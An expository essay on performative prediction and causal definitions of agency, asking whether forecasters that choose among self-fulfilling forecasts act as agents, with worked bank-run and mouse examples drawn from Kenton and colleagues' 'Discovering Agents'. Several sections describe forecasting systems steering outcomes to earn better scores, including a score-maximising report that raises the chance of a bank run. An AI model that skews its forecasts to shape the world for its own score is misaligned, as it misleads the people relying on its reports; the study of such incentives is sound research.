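# Are predictors of self-fulfilling outcomes agents? Causal definitions of agency applied to forecasters

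## Forecasts that help bring about what they forecast

A forecast is performative when announcing it changes the probability of the event it concerns. Forecasts about people are often performative, while weather forecasts rarely are, because the atmosphere doesn't respond to them. For example, a bank that expects a loan applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with this example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Forecasts can also be self-negating. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, which attracts drivers and fills the route up.

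Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether such feedback rules out accurate public forecasting. Less attention has gone to cases where several different forecasts would each prove accurate if announced, so the facts alone do not determine which one the forecaster issues. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a forecasting system that chooses among such forecasts has begun to act on the world and has become an agent, even though its designers wanted it only to predict.

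### Reports, reactions and fixed points

A forecaster announces a probability p, called the report, that some event, called the outcome, will happen. The reaction function f gives the probability of the outcome, f(p), if someone sets the report to p. When nobody reacts to the forecast, f(p) is the same for every p, say 0.3, and 0.3 is the only accurate report. When people do react, an accurate report must equal the probability it produces, so f(p) = p. A report that meets this condition is called a fixed point of f, or a self-consistent forecast.

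Influence on the outcome does not by itself produce several fixed points. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple reaction function, f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b, where p is the reported probability, b is the baseline probability, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the report pulls the outcome's probability towards p. If b = 0.3 and α = 0.5, a report of 0.7 raises the probability to 0.5, so the report has a large effect but is still wrong. Only a report of 0.3 is self-consistent, and this is true for every α below 1. At α = 1, f(p) = p, so every report is self-consistent.

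The number of fixed points depends a good deal on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a road are hermits. If the reaction function f is continuous and only falls as the reported forecast p rises, f(p) = p has just one solution, so only one forecast is accurate. Bank depositors are trackers, since each wants to withdraw if the others do. Their reaction function rises with p and can have many fixed points.

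A bank run is also the example that Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use for a forecast with several fixed points. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the prediction when deciding whether to take their money out. The probability of a run responds to the report as follows:

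f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

At p = 0.1, p = 0.6 and p = 0.9 one of the brackets is zero, the whole product vanishes, and f(p) = p remains. At any other report the product is not zero and the report is wrong, though in this example never by very much:

| Report p | Resulting probability of a run, f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 |
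| 0.75 | 0.772 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

Depositors' reactions could make each of the accurate reports come true. If the newspaper prints 0.1, most depositors see no reason to queue, and a run starts only if something else sets it off, which happens about one time in ten. If it prints 0.9, people who had trusted the bank expect everyone else to withdraw and try to get there first, and a run happens about nine times in ten. If it prints 0.6, the report alarms some depositors but not others, which gives a run a 60% chance. This balance is easily upset, since a report of 0.5 calms people enough to lower the probability to 0.476, while a report of 0.75 frightens them enough to raise it to 0.772.

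The bank's accounts don't determine which of these figures the newspaper prints. The same bank, with the same depositors, faces a small risk or a very large one depending on the printed figure, and the forecast is accurate either way. Fixed-point selection is the general term for whatever determines which figure appears, which might be a habit, a training procedure, a coin toss or a preference about banks.

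### What scoring rules reward

Forecasters, human or machine, often work for a score. Let p now stand for a list of probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, one for each possible outcome. A scoring rule S(p, i) assigns a number to the report p once outcome i has occurred. If the outcomes really have probabilities q, the expected score S(p, q) is the average of S(p, i) weighted by q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report beats the truth in expectation, and strictly proper if every report other than the truth does worse. Two strictly proper rules are in common use:

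- the logarithmic score, S(p, i) = log pᵢ
- the quadratic score, S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + … + pₙ²)

The logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. The quadratic score is a rescaled version of the Brier score, long familiar to forecasters.

The quadratic score encourages honesty. If a forecaster reports probability p for a yes-or-no event whose true probability is q, its expected score is 4pq − 2p² + 1 − 2q. The slope in p is 4(q − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting q.

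The calculation holds q fixed while p varies. With a performative forecast, q is f(p), which changes with the report, so the guarantee no longer holds. A forecaster who wants the highest expected score must now choose the report that maximizes S(p, f(p)). This report is called performatively optimal, and it need not be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues demonstrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one half of their example, the forecaster announces 0.5 + θ as the probability of heads, and heads then has probability 0.5 + μ + εθ. Setting μ and ε both to 0.2 gives a fixed point at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the announced and true probabilities are both 0.75. But the expected squared error is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3, where the forecaster announces about 0.833 and the true probability is about 0.767. The report is off by almost seven percentage points,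 yet the expected squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because the exaggerated announcement makes the coin more predictable.

### Setting a report and seeing one

To interpret the phrase "if someone sets the report to p", we need a causal model, which consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that gives its value or its probabilities from its direct causes. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Three variables are enough for the bank: its financial condition, the report and the outcome. The condition has an arrow to the outcome, since weak banks are more prone to runs, and another to the report, since a competent forecaster looks at the accounts. If depositors read the newspaper, there is also an arrow from the report to the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses the same structure in general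 form, where the features of a case affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction.

Observing a report means learning its value while every rule stays in place. Intervening on it means replacing the rule for the report with a chosen value, which removes the arrows into the report and keeps the arrows out of it. Suppose half of all banks are weak, weak banks suffer runs with probability 0.9 and sound ones with probability 0.1, the forecaster can tell them apart, and nobody reads the newspaper. Anyone who observes a report of 0.9 should expect a run with probability 0.9, because the report is evidence that the bank is weak. Anyone who orders the newspaper to print 0.9 about a bank picked at random should expect a run with probability 0.5, and the same is true if they order it to print 0.1. The report is strongly correlated with the outcome but has no effect on it. The reaction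 function describes what follows from an intervention. The distinction also matters when a forecaster reasons about its own report. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, notes that an oracle (a system that only answers questions) may model its own answer as the product of its parameters. Such an oracle should treat a candidate answer as an intervention, not as evidence, when it estimates what would follow from that answer.

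### From public predictions to performative prediction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that altered what was being forecast. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can change the course of events and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Herbert Simon, in the same year, studied election forecasts, which can start a bandwagon for the leading candidate or bring out support for the underdog. All three found that a public forecast can affect the outcome and still be correct if the reaction function, which relates the outcome to the published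 forecast, is continuous and bounded.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing to prove the result for a single probability. The graph of f sits in a square, with the reported probability p along the bottom and the resulting probability f(p) up the side. The diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. If f is continuous, its curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there f(p) = p. With more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

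This result guarantees at least one accurate public forecast, but there can be more, as in the bank-run example, where the curve meets the diagonal three times. The result also doesn't show how to find one. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Using a general model of exchange under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct prediction may not even exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

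Machine learning took up the problem much later. In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, a map D(θ) plays the role of the reaction function: it gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. They call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that stability and self-consistency are equivalent for probabilistic forecasts under a strictly proper score. In their central theorem, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The bank run fails the last condition because, near 0.6, a small change in the report causes a larger change in the probability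 of a run. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a unique stable point in that case.

Two later results help in judging the value of a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers a model's loss by fitting current conditions better, from steering, which lowers it by using the model's deployment to push the world into a state that is easier to predict. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, supplied the procedure that the 1954 theorem lacked. A learner who can only deploy predictors and observe what happens can still efficiently find one whose forecasts match the outcomes they produce, even if the reaction function is discontinuous, provided the predictor may randomise. The same paper shows that a predictor can pass every such test of accuracy and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Accuracy after the announcement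 is therefore fairly weak evidence that a forecast is a good one, and a good deal can depend on which accurate forecast people get. Research in the field has largely focused on engineering. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a recent survey, describes its aim as finding algorithms whose models operate well on the distributions that those models induce.

### The argument that predictors become agents

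The suggestion that selection among fixed points might be agency came from *Predictors as Agents*, a 2019 post by the pseudonymous interstice on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality. The post argues that a system trained purely for prediction can end up behaving like an agent. Its example is a model that receives video from a camera in an AI laboratory and learns to predict future frames. The researchers consult the model before they choose a research direction or hire someone, so its predictions affect what the camera later records. A sufficiently powerful model will learn this, and from then on an accurate prediction has to be a fixed point. A complicated environment will have many fixed points, and the model will score better on some than on others, because some futures are more random or harder to compute. The post concludes that the model will output the fixed point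 on which it scores best.

Suppose Bob is feuding with his colleague Alice, suspects her of plotting against him, and checks what the system predicts she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, his suspicion is confirmed, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on some important issue, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. Either prediction would come true. According to the post, the system will forecast whichever outcome is simpler to predict, regardless of whether Bob and Alice end up as friends.

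The same preference appears in the bank run example. An accurate report of 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected quadratic score of 0.82, while an accurate report of 0.6 has only 0.52, because the expected score is higher when the outcome is closer to certain. A forecaster that chose among accurate reports by score would therefore never report 0.6, and would have no reason to prefer a calm bank (0.1) to a probable collapse (0.9). Oesterheld and colleagues draw attention to this incentive, which is compatible with honest prediction but is an incentive to do something besides predict honestly.

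The last step is weak because training need not produce a model that seeks out the fixed points that score better. *Predictors as Agents* has a notice, added later by its author, saying that its argument was wrong for this reason. Suppose a model gives prediction A with probability 70% and prediction B with probability 30%, and each comes true when given. Its training data then contain A and B in those same proportions. Training improves the model's account of both but does not raise the share of B, even if B is much easier to predict. The author still expected the model's learning bias to give simpler fixed points more weight, but no longer regarded this as optimisation.

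That correction removes one reason for thinking the predictor will give the best-scoring forecast. More than one forecast could still prove accurate, however, and Heitzig has since restated the worry without relying on a prediction about training. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each prove accurate if given. The oracle's answer will affect the company, but her question doesn't determine which of these numbers it should give, and a capable system could learn to skew the rule it uses to choose. Heitzig counts any such choice as an act. This claim is much broader than the one in the forum post, and perhaps too broad, since it would cover a rule that nobody would think of as pursuing anything.

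Suppose two newspapers both print 0.1 as the probability that the bank will fail. One uses a program that starts at zero and corrects the figure until it matches the probability that printing it would produce. The other uses a program that searches all such self-consistent figures for the one that keeps the bank open. Their reports are identical and equally accurate. If an agent is a system that would adapt its output if that output had different consequences, we may be able to tell the two programs apart by changing what printing 0.1 leads to. But changing the consequences can also change which reports are accurate. If the government guaranteed all deposits and 0.9 stopped being self-consistent, a forecaster that moved from 0.9 to 0.1 might only be tracking, that is, changing its report because a different one had become accurate. Steering, in the sense that matters for agency, means choosing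 a report because of what announcing it brings about. The question is whether choosing one self-consistent forecast over another is ever steering, or only giving one of several accurate answers.

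## The causal definition: agents as systems that would adapt

Whether a forecaster steers depends on what it would have reported if its reports had led to something else. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of question to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from the information available. The group, mostly at DeepMind, wanted a way to check causal diagrams of AI systems, since researchers had often just assumed which parts to draw as agents. The paper, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, also describes experiments that would find the agents in a system and the goals they pursue, under certain assumptions.

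### Reasons and accidents

The definition starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent produces its outputs for reasons. An agent takes an action because it expects the action to bring about something it wants. For example, a firm sets its price to make a profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of this, it would probably charge a different price.

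Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any plug could, so its effect alone doesn't show whether it is there to stop the water. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size, and water would get past it.

The firm has to learn about a change in its customers before it can respond. If it never heard of the change, it would keep its old price, but that wouldn't show that it isn't an agent. A test of whether a system meets the definition therefore has to change the consequences of the system's actions and give it a chance to find out. Unlike some other accounts of goal-directedness, the definition doesn't require planning, self-awareness or large ambitions, so quite simple systems can meet it.

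### Rules as variables

Kenton and colleagues' mechanised causal model includes the variables of an ordinary causal model, called object-level variables, and adds variables for the rules that govern them. Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism variable, M(V), which represents how V depends on its object-level causes.

Their running example is a mouse on a row of three squares, starting in the middle. It has three object-level variables:

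- D is the direction in which the mouse sets off, left or right.
- X is the square where it ends up. The floor is icy, so X matches D with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips the other way.
- U is 1 if the mouse gets a piece of cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

D affects X, and X affects U. The mechanism M(D) is the mouse's decision rule, M(X) is the slip parameter p, and M(U) is the cheese parameter q.

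Mechanisms can also affect one another, although causal modellers usually assume they are independent. This assumption is reasonable for physical laws. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. The assumption fails for a mouse that knows its surroundings, because the mouse's decision rule depends on p and q. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods that rely on independent mechanisms don't apply when one of the mechanisms is an agent's decision rule.

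An arrow can run from M(U) to M(D), even though the mouse gets its cheese after it chooses, because the arrow summarizes past learning. Kenton and colleagues explain such arrows with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly pulls one of several slot-machine arms and collects a reward. The program's rule for the second round depends on which arm it pulled in the first round and what reward it got, and that reward depended on the machine's odds. The odds therefore influence the second-round rule through a chain of causes that runs forward in time. If we leave the first round's arm and reward out of the diagram, the chain shrinks to a single arrow from the odds to the rule. Merging the two rounds' mechanisms then gives a diagram in which the reward mechanism affects the choice mechanism.

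Repetition also explains the difference between two kinds of intervention. A mechanism intervention changes p or q in every trial, so the mouse can learn about the change and adapt to it. To see whether its decision rule has changed, the experimenter watches many trials (strictly, infinitely many) after its learning has settled. An object-level intervention changes one variable in just one of these later trials, for example by moving the mouse from the right-hand square to the left. If the mouse learns only from earlier trials, it can't adapt to this. Similarly, changing the public's reaction to a single forecast after its publication would not test whether the forecaster adapts.

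### When an arrow marks a goal

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares where it ends up only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues distinguish goals from means by cutting causal links and checking which responses remain.

Their tool for this is the structural mechanism intervention, a change to the mechanism of V that makes V independent of its object-level causes. If m is the new mechanism and Pa(V) stands for those causes, the condition is

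Pr(V | Pa(V), do(M(V) = m)) = Pr(V | do(M(V) = m))

where "do" marks an intervention. In the mouse's world, p = 0.5 has this effect on X, because the mouse is then equally likely to end up on either side whichever way it sets off. Setting q = 0.5 does the same for U. Since these are mechanism interventions, the mouse gets to learn that the link is gone.

An arrow from M(W) to M(V) is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

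1. M(V) still responds to M(W) under some structural interventions that stop W from affecting its children, the variables that W directly causes.
2. M(V) doesn't respond to M(W) under any structural interventions that stop V from affecting its own children.

The first condition rules out variables that matter only because of what they lead to. The second requires V to respond because of its own effects. A system that kept responding to W after its output lost all influence would be responding for some other reason.

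### Finding the agent in the mouse's world

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm draws the mechanised graph from experiments, and their second identifies the agents from the graph. Both depend on how the mouse's behaviour changes with p and q. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), because it succeeds if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Subtracting the corresponding chance for going left gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The mouse should go right when this difference is positive and left when it is negative.

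| p | q | Chance of cheese if it sets off right | Chance of cheese if it sets off left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

Moving the cheese to the left makes the mouse choose left instead of right. So does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. If both changes are made, the mouse chooses right again. A smaller increase in slipperiness, from q = 0.9 to q = 0.6, makes the cheese harder to get but doesn't change the best choice. An experimenter who tried only that change would see no adaptation and might wrongly conclude that the mouse isn't an agent.

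The first algorithm works as follows:

1. Take two of the six variables, say M(X) and M(D). Hold the other four fixed, vary the first and see whether the second changes. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every ordered pair and for every way of fixing the remaining variables.
2. Check that the result has the right form, with exactly one mechanism for each object-level variable and no arrows from the object level back to the mechanisms.
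3. For each arrow from one mechanism M(W) to another M(V), cut W off from its children. If M(V) still responds, mark the arrow as terminal for the time being.
4. Cut V off from its children. If M(V) still responds to M(W), remove the mark.

Holding q at 0.9 and changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse go left instead of right, so the algorithm draws an arrow from M(X) to M(D). The same change with q held at 0.5 would have produced no response, so the algorithm has to try many settings. Changing q while holding p at 0.75 gives the arrow from M(U) to M(D). No arrow runs from the mouse's decision rule to the other two mechanisms, because neither the ice nor the placement of the cheese depends on what the mouse does.

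The edge from M(X) fails the first condition. Once q = 0.5, the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of cheese, so the mouse stops responding to the ice. The edge from M(U) passes the first condition, since U has no children to cut off and the mouse responds to q. It also passes the second, because with p = 0.5 the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up, so moving the cheese no longer changes its decision rule. The edge from M(U) is the only terminal edge in the graph.

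The second algorithm labels a variable a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the mouse example, the algorithm labels D a decision, U the mouse's utility and X a chance variable. A chain of causes whose mechanisms don't depend on each other has no terminal edges, so the algorithm finds no agent in it.

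Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for the reverse step, converting a diagram of decisions and utilities into a mechanised graph. They use the method to correct earlier diagrams of an actor-critic learning system and a content recommender.

### What the guarantee rests on

The central theorem of *Discovering Agents* concerns a system that really does consist of agents with decisions and utilities. If the system meets five assumptions, the two algorithms recover its true diagram:

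- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, and the causal paths from decisions to utilities join everything that belongs to one agent and nothing that belongs to different agents.
- Every agent makes the best available choice after any set of mechanism interventions, taking the other agents' choices into account.
- When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always breaks the tie in the same way.
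- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, or set it to any constant if it has none.

Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive and give two cases that break it. In one, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. Both have the same utility, so the second algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. In the other case, one agent's choice affects only another agent's utility. The first agent can still benefit, because the second agent responds to the first's decision rule and that response affects the first agent's utility. The algorithm doesn't detect this effect and labels the first agent's choice as a chance variable. A forecaster could have this kind of indirect influence if people responded to its reputation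 for issuing certain forecasts as well as to the forecasts themselves.

The assumption about ties keeps an agent from switching arbitrarily when a cut makes all its options equally good. With p = 0.5, for example, a mouse that broke ties arbitrarily might go left after one change in q and right after another, and an experimenter could mistake this for a response to q. Ties are common among self-consistent forecasts. In the bank-run example, accurate reports of 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same expected quadratic score.

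The assumption that terminal edges lead only into decisions matters more than it may seem, because in the proof it prevents the algorithm from labelling a non-decision as a decision. The theorem therefore shows that the method recovers agents from a system in which only agents adapt in the specified way. The further claim that anything which adapts in that way is an agent is the definition itself, not a result of the theorem, and we have to judge it by whether it gives sensible answers in cases we understand.

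An experimenter who only wants to avoid missing a decision needs much less. According to Kenton and colleagues, the second algorithm will find a decision if four conditions hold, although it may also produce false positives:

- The model includes the agent's utility or something on the causal path from the decision to the utility.
- That variable matters enough to the agent for its mechanism to shape the agent's behaviour.
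- The experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's best policy for controlling it.
- The agent is able to respond to those changes.

So a positive result needs a closer look before anyone calls the system an agent. The change from q = 0.9 to q = 0.6 showed that a negative result is only as reliable as the interventions used to obtain it.

### Different variables, different agents

The method takes the list of variables as given, and a different list can lead to a different answer. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings.

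If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and correctness, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility, because the designer would have drawn a different blueprint if the factory read blueprints by a different convention or if people measured temperature on a different scale. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a change of scale would have led to a different thermometer. If we leave out correctness instead, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer.

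Kenton and colleagues find none of these descriptions unreasonable. In the second model, the thermometer's mechanism stands for the whole process that produced it, including the work of the designer, who did choose to make it that way. Still, a reader who saw only that diagram might think the thermometer was doing the choosing. More generally, when a model leaves out a decision, the decision label can move to its direct effects, and when it leaves out a utility, the utility label can move to its direct causes. Whether a thermostat or a policy that has stopped learning counts as an agent likewise depends on whether the model includes the process that made it.

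Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables and mechanisms that they know how to measure and change. They also warn that merging variables into coarser ones can affect whether the method finds an agent. The summary of the journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), is more qualified on this point than the original abstract, claiming an algorithm for discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

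### Judging agents by what they do

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gave an earlier formal definition that also started from Dennett but needed no experiments. It compared two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A device description specifies which output follows each input. An agent description derives the outputs from a goal, with some allowance for mistakes. G is the probability of the observed behaviour under all the agent descriptions together, and H is its probability under all the device descriptions. If the two kinds start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is G/(G + H). In the idealised version for devices, a description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter descriptions count for more.

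A falling stone is a device on this account. Newtonian physics predicts its parabolic path directly, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of the path to be explained. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a much better candidate for agency, because describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas saying that it wants to win at Go takes very few words. Orseau and colleagues tested their definition in a small grid world with four coloured balloons as possible goals, and found that some paths were better described as those of a device and others as those of an agent.

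Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the definition. First, if a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as one choice between left and right, its behaviour already has a very short description, and naming a goal can't shorten it. Second, the definition depends only on what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The rock is perhaps not the best example, since "stays where it is" is also a very short description and names no goal. The objection is stronger for the two newspaper programs that both print 0.1, only one of which searches for the figure that keeps the bank open. If both have printed the same figures in every case so far, we can't tell them apart from their records.

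Observation does have the practical advantage of needing only a record of what the system did. Kenton and colleagues ask the experimenter to change how the world responds and then wait for the system to adapt, which is easy enough with a mouse in a box but impossible with the depositors of a real bank.

### Criticism and later work

Some of the sharpest criticism came from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, two members of the original group, wrote with two other researchers. They object that the 2022 paper never settles what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right and then moves. One diagram of this situation has mechanism variables and another doesn't, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the diagram that has them, although both represent essentially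 the same causal model.

Ryan Carey, who works on causal models of incentives, made a similar point in a comment on zac_kenton's summary post *Discovering Agents* (2022) on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He agreed that the definition works well on diagrams that neatly divide mechanisms from object-level variables, but a physical system doesn't come with that division.

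The bandit derivation answers part of this objection. When a situation repeats, whatever stays the same across rounds while the system learns can count as a mechanism, and whatever varies between rounds belongs to the object level. This works for a forecaster that issues thousands of similar forecasts and learns from the results. It helps much less with a one-off election forecast, where nothing repeats and the modeller has to decide what the forecaster could have learned about.

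MacDermott and colleagues also dislike the yes-or-no verdict and the difficulty of applying the method. They propose a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a possible goal, they calculate the most random behaviour that would achieve each level of success. The measure is how much better the best-fitting of these behaviours predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. A mouse that goes towards visible cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any goal that it can't affect, which fits the causal definition well.

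In one experiment, the measure fell from 2.4 to almost nothing as random moves replaced more and more of a good policy's moves in a grid world. In another, extending the goal from one square to four made it easier to reach. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it.

This approach is limited because it scores a system only under the conditions in which it operates. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different situations. They suggest that testing behaviour under interventions, as in the 2022 paper, might separate a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour in one setting. So even with a graded score, we still need to intervene to tell whether a system is tracking an outcome or steering it.

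Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take the dependence on modelling choices much further. They argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of commitments about four things:

- where the system ends and its environment begins
- which causal variables show whether it is the source of its own actions
- what counts as really pursuing a goal
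- which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation

They credit the second point to Kenton and colleagues. On the third, they note that we can describe any system as if it had a goal. For example, we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

The fourth point matters most for a definition based on adaptation. If a forecasting program assigns a higher risk to a weak bank than to a sound one, we can say that it adapts to each bank or that it applies one fixed rule to different inputs. Kenton and colleagues count only changes in the rule as adaptation. But as in the example of the mouse that sees its cheese, a modeller can often treat the same fact either as an input to the rule or as a condition that shapes it.

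Abel and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that the commitments in a frame are arbitrary, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Their conclusion does limited damage to the causal definition, because once we have settled the variables and the ways of changing them, experiments determine whether a system's policy responds, and two people who share a frame should get the same answer. But anyone who calls a forecaster an agent needs to specify which variables the model contains and which changes the forecaster could learn about.

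Other researchers have built adaptation into their models instead of testing for it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, follows work by Richens and Everitt and by Ward and colleagues in defining an agent as a map from interventions to policies. For each change to the world, the map gives the policy the system would follow. The agent is robustly capable if that policy is the best one after every change.

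In the paper's example, a system answers questions about the wind from a set of measurements. If a shift makes the wind measurements read "no wind", a robustly capable system stops repeating them and answers from its prior expectations or the other measurements. The system adapts to a change in its evidence, and its answers need not affect the wind. The paper notes that its results also apply to systems that are not agents. A map from interventions to policies shows that a system adapts, while the cuts that Kenton and colleagues make can also show which effects of its output, if any, the adaptation depends on.

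## A scored forecaster under the definition

Forecasters usually earn a score for accuracy, and under the causal definition this score plays much the same role as the mouse's cheese. Three variables are enough to show this: the report D, whose value is p, the outcome Y, and the score S, which depends on both. Each has a mechanism. M(D) is the rule that produces the report, M(Y) is the rule that produces the outcome, and M(S) is the scoring rule. If the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, M(Y) is a base rate q. If people react to the forecast, there is also an arrow from D to Y, and M(Y) is the reaction function f.

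Researchers at DeepMind drew both versions of this graph before the causal definition existed. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) uses the version without the arrow for ordinary supervised learning, in which a system's answers don't affect the labels it learns from. The paper adds the arrow for a system that predicts share prices and is scored after traders have acted on the prediction. If such a system predicted that a share would be worthless in a week and enough people trusted it, the company could quickly go bankrupt, and the prediction would earn full marks. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) has a similar graph for a question-answering system.

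In both papers, the answer is a decision and the reward is a utility because the researchers drew them that way. The two algorithms in *Discovering Agents* can test that choice. *Discovering Agents* doesn't apply them to a forecaster of this kind, so the conclusions below apply the paper's definitions to a new case and are not results it reports.

### When the forecast influences nothing

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain, and we retrain it after every change until it gives the report with the best expected score. If it rains on 30% of days, the expected quadratic score for a report p is 0.58 − 2(p − 0.3)², so training leads to a report of 0.3. If we reverse the sign of the scoring rule, the expected score becomes 2(p − 0.3)² − 0.58. This rewards distance from 0.3, so training leads to a report of 1, the farthest probability from 0.3.

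The report responds to the scoring rule, so an arrow runs from M(S) to M(D). This edge is terminal if the response survives cutting S off from its children and disappears when D is cut off from its effects. The first condition holds because S has no children. To test the second, a structural intervention makes S depend on neither the report nor the weather, for example by giving the forecaster five points every day or setting the score by a coin toss. Every report then has the same expected score, so training has nothing to improve, and switching between such scoring rules doesn't change the report. The edge is therefore terminal, which makes D a decision and S its goal.

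In this test, S is both the variable whose mechanism we change and the variable that we cut off from D. Changing M(S) back to a scoring rule that depends on the report would undo the cut, so we must compare only scoring rules that ignore the report. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss this case separately, but it arises in their bandit example, where the choice of arm affects the reward directly and they still draw a terminal edge.

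There is also an arrow from M(Y) to M(D), because the trained report rises when the share of rainy days rises from 30% to 70%. This arrow isn't terminal, because a forecaster whose score ignores the weather has no reason to follow the weather. The outcome Y is therefore a chance variable. The arrow exists even though the report has no effect on the rain, so if a forecaster adapts to a change in how outcomes come about, that is not evidence that it influences them.

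### When people react

In the bank-run example, a forecaster trained to maximize its expected quadratic score would report 1, which is not one of the three fixed points. This report produces a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected score of 0.892, compared with 0.82 for an accurate report of 0.1 or 0.9. If we reverse the scoring rule, the best report is about 0.52, which makes a run about as likely as not.

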